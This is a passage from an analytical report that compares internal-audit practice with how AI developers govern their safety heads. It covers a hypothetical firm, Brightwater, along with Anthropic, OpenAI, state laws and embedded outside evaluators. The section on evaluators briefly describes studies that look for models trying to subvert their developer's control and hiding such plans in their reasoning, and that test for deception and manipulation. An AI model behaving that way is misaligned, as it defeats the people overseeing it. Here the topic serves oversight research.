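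Brightwater could reduce the temptation by agreeing on her next job when it appoints her, for example a research post at her old level that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. The safety committee shouldn't offer her a promotion of its own, because directors may want good news too, especially in the year of a share sale.

The lack of standards is likely to do more damage. When the chief audit executive tells the board about the broken sprinklers, she can say that Standard 11.5 required it. A safety head who reports something outside the company's policy is giving a personal opinion, and everyone knows she could have kept it to herself. Her directors also have less experience to judge it by. A veteran of audit committees has seen hundreds of findings and knows that most end in a repair, while a member of a new safety committee may have seen only five and may treat the next one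 as a catastrophe.

Both problems increase the fear of overreaction, so a line to the board could make a safety head more guarded than an auditor would be. The best remedy is probably to agree in advance on what each kind of news will lead to. Brightwater might have a "note", which commits the directors only to ask about it at the next session, a "concern", which requires a written answer from the chief executive within a week, and a "warning", which puts a release on hold. The safety head could then mention an odd result shortly before a launch without worrying that she had cancelled it. She might label everything a note, so the head of safety assurance should check for that.

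The job market could make a head of AI safety either more or less willing to speak up than an internal auditor. A refrigerator company's auditor can move to a bank or a hospital, while a safety head who falls out with one developer has only a handful of others to try, and their executives may not want someone known for delaying releases. But people who can test advanced models are scarce, and a well-known researcher could probably find work at an evaluator or a university within weeks. She may worry more about losing her shares. If $3 million of them are due over the next year and she forfeits them on dismissal, a warning could cost her far more than a salary. The company could promise to deliver the shares even if it dismisses her within a year of a warning, except for serious misconduct.

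Some differences between auditors and safety heads come from what they report rather than from their profession. A fraud finding implicates somebody, whereas a model's ability to break into a simulated network in 7 of 25 attempts needn't be anyone's fault. In the global survey, at least 70 per cent of the auditors who had felt pressure said one reason was that the audit would reflect badly on important managers. A safety head may therefore find it easier to report a dangerous ability than an auditor does to report a fraud. Reporting a weak filter is closer to the auditor's situation, because the engineer who built it could be blamed.

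The auditors in the experiments were also judging other people's work. None of the experiments covers self-criticism, such as a safety head reporting that her own team's tests were poor, so the results apply more directly to the head of safety assurance.

In a 2012 study included in Nkansa and colleagues' review, Stefaniak and colleagues found that internal auditors were less likely than external auditors to side with management about how serious a weakness in computer controls was. This is evidence against hearing only from outside evaluators, which directors who mistrust employees altogether might prefer. Outsiders have clients to keep, and an AI evaluator that depends on a few developers for access may be under more pressure to please them than an accounting firm is to please its clients.

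The finding on competence probably applies best to AI safety, because it doesn't depend on certificates or professional bodies. A team that can't design a hard test will report good news no matter whom it reports to. If Brightwater can afford either two more skilled testers or an elaborate set of board procedures this year, Ege's results favour the testers. The reporting line costs very little, so there is seldom a reason to choose between it and skilled testers.

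Brightwater could also collect its own evidence by having the head of safety assurance ask every tester, anonymously and once a year, the question from the global survey: has anyone directed you to suppress or significantly change a result you believed was valid? "Prefer not to answer" should be an option. In a team of 20, the auditors' rate of 23 per cent would mean four or five people saying yes, and another two would decline to answer. A team that small can't produce reliable statistics, but even one "yes" would give the directors something specific to ask about at the next private session.

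## How AI developers' present arrangements compare

Brightwater's directors appoint their safety head, approve her pay and meet with her privately. At real AI developers, outsiders can often find out who decides on a release, but they can seldom find out who has the power to dismiss the person advising against it.

The table compares six companies on six questions drawn from the internal audit model. "Not stated" means only that the safety policies and accounts discussed below don't give a clear answer. It doesn't mean "no", because a committee charter, a securities filing or an employment contract might give one.

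| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the board appoint and remove the safety head? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does the safety head have a functional line to independent directors? | Partly. The full board receives risk reports and approves changes to the safety policy. | Not stated, though a committee of directors can halt a release | Not stated. Microsoft mentions board oversight in general terms. |
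| Must directors hold private sessions with the safety head? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can the safety head escalate alone? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does someone else check the safety work? | Yes, though the yearly review covers only procedure | Partly, through short pilots with outside assessors | Microsoft mentions internal audit |
| Is any of this public? | Much of it | Some of it | Some of it |

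### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety head is called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, the officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models, reviewing major contracts, overseeing whether the policy gets enough resources, handling reports of noncompliance, and deciding what the policy means in doubtful cases. This is much like the job Brightwater's safety head had before the company split it up, so the officer can't give directors assurance on most of these duties.

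The policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" but has no rule on who appoints the officer, who can remove them or who sets their pay. An undated essay, *who elected anthropic*, names Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, as the officer. Anthropic gave Kaplan the post in October 2024, when he was also its chief science officer. If he still holds both posts, he is judging the risks of research close to his own.

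A founder in this role would at least be hard to fire. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. But a founder presumably also has a large financial stake in the company's success, and an ordinary employee who took over the role would not have the same protection.

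Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Company experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead. Afterwards they must promptly send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the directors.

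Sending directors the internal criticism is a good idea. Anthropic's directors can see what the company's own experts objected to, whereas WorldCom's audit committee usually got a summary that executives had already negotiated. But Anthropic's directors normally see these objections only after the decision, and the chief executive is also a director.

The policy contains no procedure for a disagreement between the two decision-makers. Since both must approve a plan, the officer might be able to veto it, or the chief executive might prevail as the more senior of the two. The policy also does not specify whether the officer could take such a dispute to the directors without the chief executive. Sharma thinks investors should ask how the company would resolve disagreements among management, the board and the trust.

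Anthropic's board and trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report in one situation, when the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. Brightwater's chief executive made a similar argument about a competitor's model. At Anthropic, the decision could then have passed from him to the board and the trust, but only if somebody judged that the argument played "a major role", and the policy does not specify who makes that judgement.

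### Complaints about the policy

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated, so nobody can keep a complaint from the directors just by rejecting it. The company must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

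These rules protect staff from a bad safety officer better than they protect a good officer from a bad chief executive. A junior tester worried about the officer has a defined route to a director, but the policy has no matching provision for complaints about the chief executive. An officer with such a complaint may well have a route in practice, since founders talk to each other. The director who receives a complaint about the officer need not be independent, and the board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president.

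### Who checks Anthropic's safety work

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't cover results. A reviewer could confirm that the officer approved a Risk Report and that the board received it promptly, without asking whether the tests in the report were hard enough.

The reviewer also has to work with rules that keep changing. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect less than five months later. A review of the whole year would have to establish which of the five versions applied on the day of each decision.

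Anthropic also reviews its own compliance. In October 2024 it disclosed that an early review had found two lapses. The company had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and it had left some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of its tests. It judged that neither lapse had made its models much less safe. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing. The extension may have been sensible, but when managers respond to an auditor's finding of a missed deadline by moving the deadline, directors should hear from the auditor whether the new one is adequate.

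External reviewers of the Risk Reports assess the reasoning, state where they disagree, and judge whether Anthropic has redacted too much. Anthropic must commission a review when a report covers a model above the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request a review at any time and to approve the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company.

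The weakness of this review is that it can finish after the board receives the report. Suppose Anthropic sends a Risk Report to its board on 1 March. Reviewers must receive it by 8 March and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive on 7 April, more than a month after the chief executive and the officer approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board sees the report. In the meantime, it shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, some of whom may notice if the report leaves out a bad result.

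### Anthropic's board and trust

Sharma, citing the share filing, reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models. This committee is the obvious body for a safety head to report to. Sharma doesn't say whether all its members are independent, whether it has a say in the safety head's appointment and pay, or whether it meets the safety head without other executives, but the committee's charter should cover these points.

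The company listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 as a "controlled company", meaning that a single holder or group has more than half the votes for electing directors. Like the New York exchange, Nasdaq exempts such companies from having a majority of independent directors, but not from having an independent audit committee. They also needn't let independent directors set executives' pay and nominate directors, though the independent directors must still meet regularly by themselves. Nasdaq has no internal audit requirement, so it would not oblige Anthropic to have a chief audit executive either. Anthropic may go further than these rules require.

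The Long-Term Benefit Trust makes up for some of this. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), it is designed to have five trustees, and it appoints and removes four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Unlike a chief executive who controls the whole board, Anthropic's founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent to vote out the directors the trust has chosen.

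This protection has limits. One of the trust's four seats needs additional approvals. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Few outside shareholders could sue to enforce the trust agreement, because an investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year before suing and throughout the lawsuit. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

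The trust gets regular briefings on models, tests and safeguards, but under the policy the officer doesn't report to it for a work plan or a budget. Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees who aren't specialists could still ask the officer the same awkward questions every quarter without executives present, as a good audit committee does.

### OpenAI's committee can halt a release

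At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Up to this point, OpenAI gives its safety staff less formal power than Anthropic does, because the group only advises.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's commercial business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. In October 2025, during a corporate reorganisation, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. The memorandum lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

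The last part is unusually strong because it lets the committee act on a danger for which nobody has set a threshold, without having to find that anyone has broken a rule. And because the power is in an agreement with a state official, the company can't quietly drop it as it could an internal policy.

The committee's power to halt releases is useful only if it learns of problems in time. Wells Fargo's directors had plenty of authority over the branches but too little information about them. It is unclear from Stokel-Walker's account whether the head of OpenAI's safety work can approach the committee without Altman, whether the advisory group must report its disagreements with him, or whether the committee meets safety staff in private. If none of these is true, the committee would be relying for information on the executive whose decisions it is supposed to check.

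Another difficulty is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Such a director might support a launch because the business needs the revenue, then have to consider the next day whether to halt it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI has partly addressed this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings as a non-voting observer. At least two people therefore have access to commercial discussions or safety decisions without a vote on the company's business. A rule keeping most committee members off the commercial board would be better still, for the same reason that Brightwater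 keeps large investors from forming a majority.

Outsiders can read about the committee's power but not about how it uses that power, since Kolter has stayed silent on past delays. A company could disclose the number of interventions each year without naming the models, and outsiders would learn much more from that than from the memorandum.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The safety frameworks these four companies published in 2025 described governance only briefly. None specified who appoints or removes the head of safety, or provided for that person to meet privately with directors. California law has since required large developers to publish such frameworks, so newer versions may contain more.

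Microsoft came closest to the internal audit model. Its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 was subject to the company's wider governance procedures, including independent internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft's internal auditors could therefore check whether its AI teams followed the framework, much as they check its accounts, and report the results to the audit committee. The framework did not show whether the auditors had done so or had the expertise to judge a test for dangerous abilities.

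The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied on internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, to review and approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous level of ability. A council makes it harder for one executive to approve a model without proper scrutiny. But its members work for the company, so it is part of management and can't replace a committee of independent directors.

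Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, left the final judgement on risk to senior decision-makers, who would consult researchers inside and outside the company. Like Anthropic, Meta is a controlled company on Nasdaq, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. Anthropic's founders must accept four directors chosen by somebody else, but Meta has no equivalent of the trust. A safety head at Meta who disagreed with Zuckerberg could appeal only to directors whom he can replace.

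xAI's 2025 framework called for "risk owners", each responsible for a particular danger such as cyberattacks. In the language of the three lines model, these people are in the first or second line. Naming them is useful, since directors then know whom to question, but somebody else would still have to check their work.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their internal governance practices and their use of outside assessors. The law doesn't prescribe those practices, so a company could comply by accurately describing a safety head who answers only to the chief executive.

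The law's whistleblower provisions do more for a safety head. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A large developer must give these employees a way to report dangers anonymously within the company. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. A complaint about the chief executive should therefore bypass the chief executive and reach the other directors.

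Quarterly reporting is of little use for a release next Friday. But SB 53 also protects these employees if they report to the state's attorney general or federal authorities and have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. In California, the law might therefore protect a safety head who reports a lawful but dangerous release, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act probably wouldn't.

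New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The short deadline may indirectly help a head of AI safety, because executives who must notify the state within three days need someone who can quickly tell them what happened. It would also be awkward if the directors learned of an incident after the state did.

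Illinois comes closest to requiring assurance. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits resemble external audit more than internal audit. A yearly audit can establish whether a company keeps to its framework, but the company may release and retire several models between audits. A developer could make the audits more credible by having independent directors choose the auditor, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires for company accounts.

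None of these laws, then, gives a safety head dual reporting or private sessions. A developer that wants them has to create them itself.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Internal auditors do much of this work, apart from the publicity.

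In October, Anthropic began working with a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess.

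OpenAI followed on 16 November with embedded assessments by four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for agreeing on scope, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

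The work itself is close to what Brightwater's head of safety assurance would do. Transluce plans to review whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six of its people will look for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors. They will examine training, testing and the models' use inside OpenAI, and ask whether anyone could detect such a plan in a model's reasoning.

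| | Internal auditors with a line to the board | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | Usually the company | METR | Four outside organisations |
| **Duration** | Permanent | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
| **Scope** | A plan that the board approves | Access similar to an employee's | Agreed in advance with OpenAI |
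| **Main audience** | Directors | The public | The company and the public |
| **What the audience may miss** | Little, if the charter works | Evidence that Anthropic redacts | Evidence that OpenAI redacts, or results that it delays |

Transluce's six weeks are long enough to examine a set of tests, but probably too short to find out whether the company fixes any gaps. Apollo Research has four months, roughly the time between major releases that Gomez and colleagues estimated, so its team might follow one model through a full release cycle. An internal auditor would still be there for the next model and, if the same gap came back, could ask why.

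OpenAI's programme is also narrower than Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord, in which AI companies committed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

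### Who gets to see the evidence

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that, before the programmes started, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. An early example of this control is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which evaluators examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. They could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

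METR had negotiated the right to disclose that this had happened, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI to explain the limits on its work. These rights are an advantage over internal audit, whose reports normally stay inside the company. Readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the reasoning, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

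Letting evaluators report directly to the board would solve a large part of this problem. Anthropic made the redactions because competitors might benefit, which is no reason to keep the evidence from its own directors. If METR met the safety and risk committee in private after each assessment, people with authority over the company could see the full evidence and ask which interpretation the evaluators favoured. The public would get the conclusions and know that independent directors had seen the rest. Brightwater could write such a meeting into its contract with any evaluator.

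Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that the team is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

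How much the social ties matter depends on the evaluators' role. If they are meant to act as external auditors, whose opinions outsiders rely on, Gyges's standard is the right one. Internal auditors could never meet it, since they eat lunch with the people they audit and draw a salary from the same company. Their work is credible because executives can't dismiss them or cut their budget without asking the directors.

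The evaluators' dependence on the company's goodwill is therefore the stronger objection. Amodei's pledge and METR's right to publish would make ending the arrangement embarrassing for Anthropic, but that embarrassment would fade, and a company can let an agreement lapse more quietly than it can fire someone. Anthropic already needs the trust to approve its choice of external reviewers for Risk Reports. It could also require the trust's consent before it removes an evaluator from the embedded team, narrows the team's access or declines to renew the agreement.
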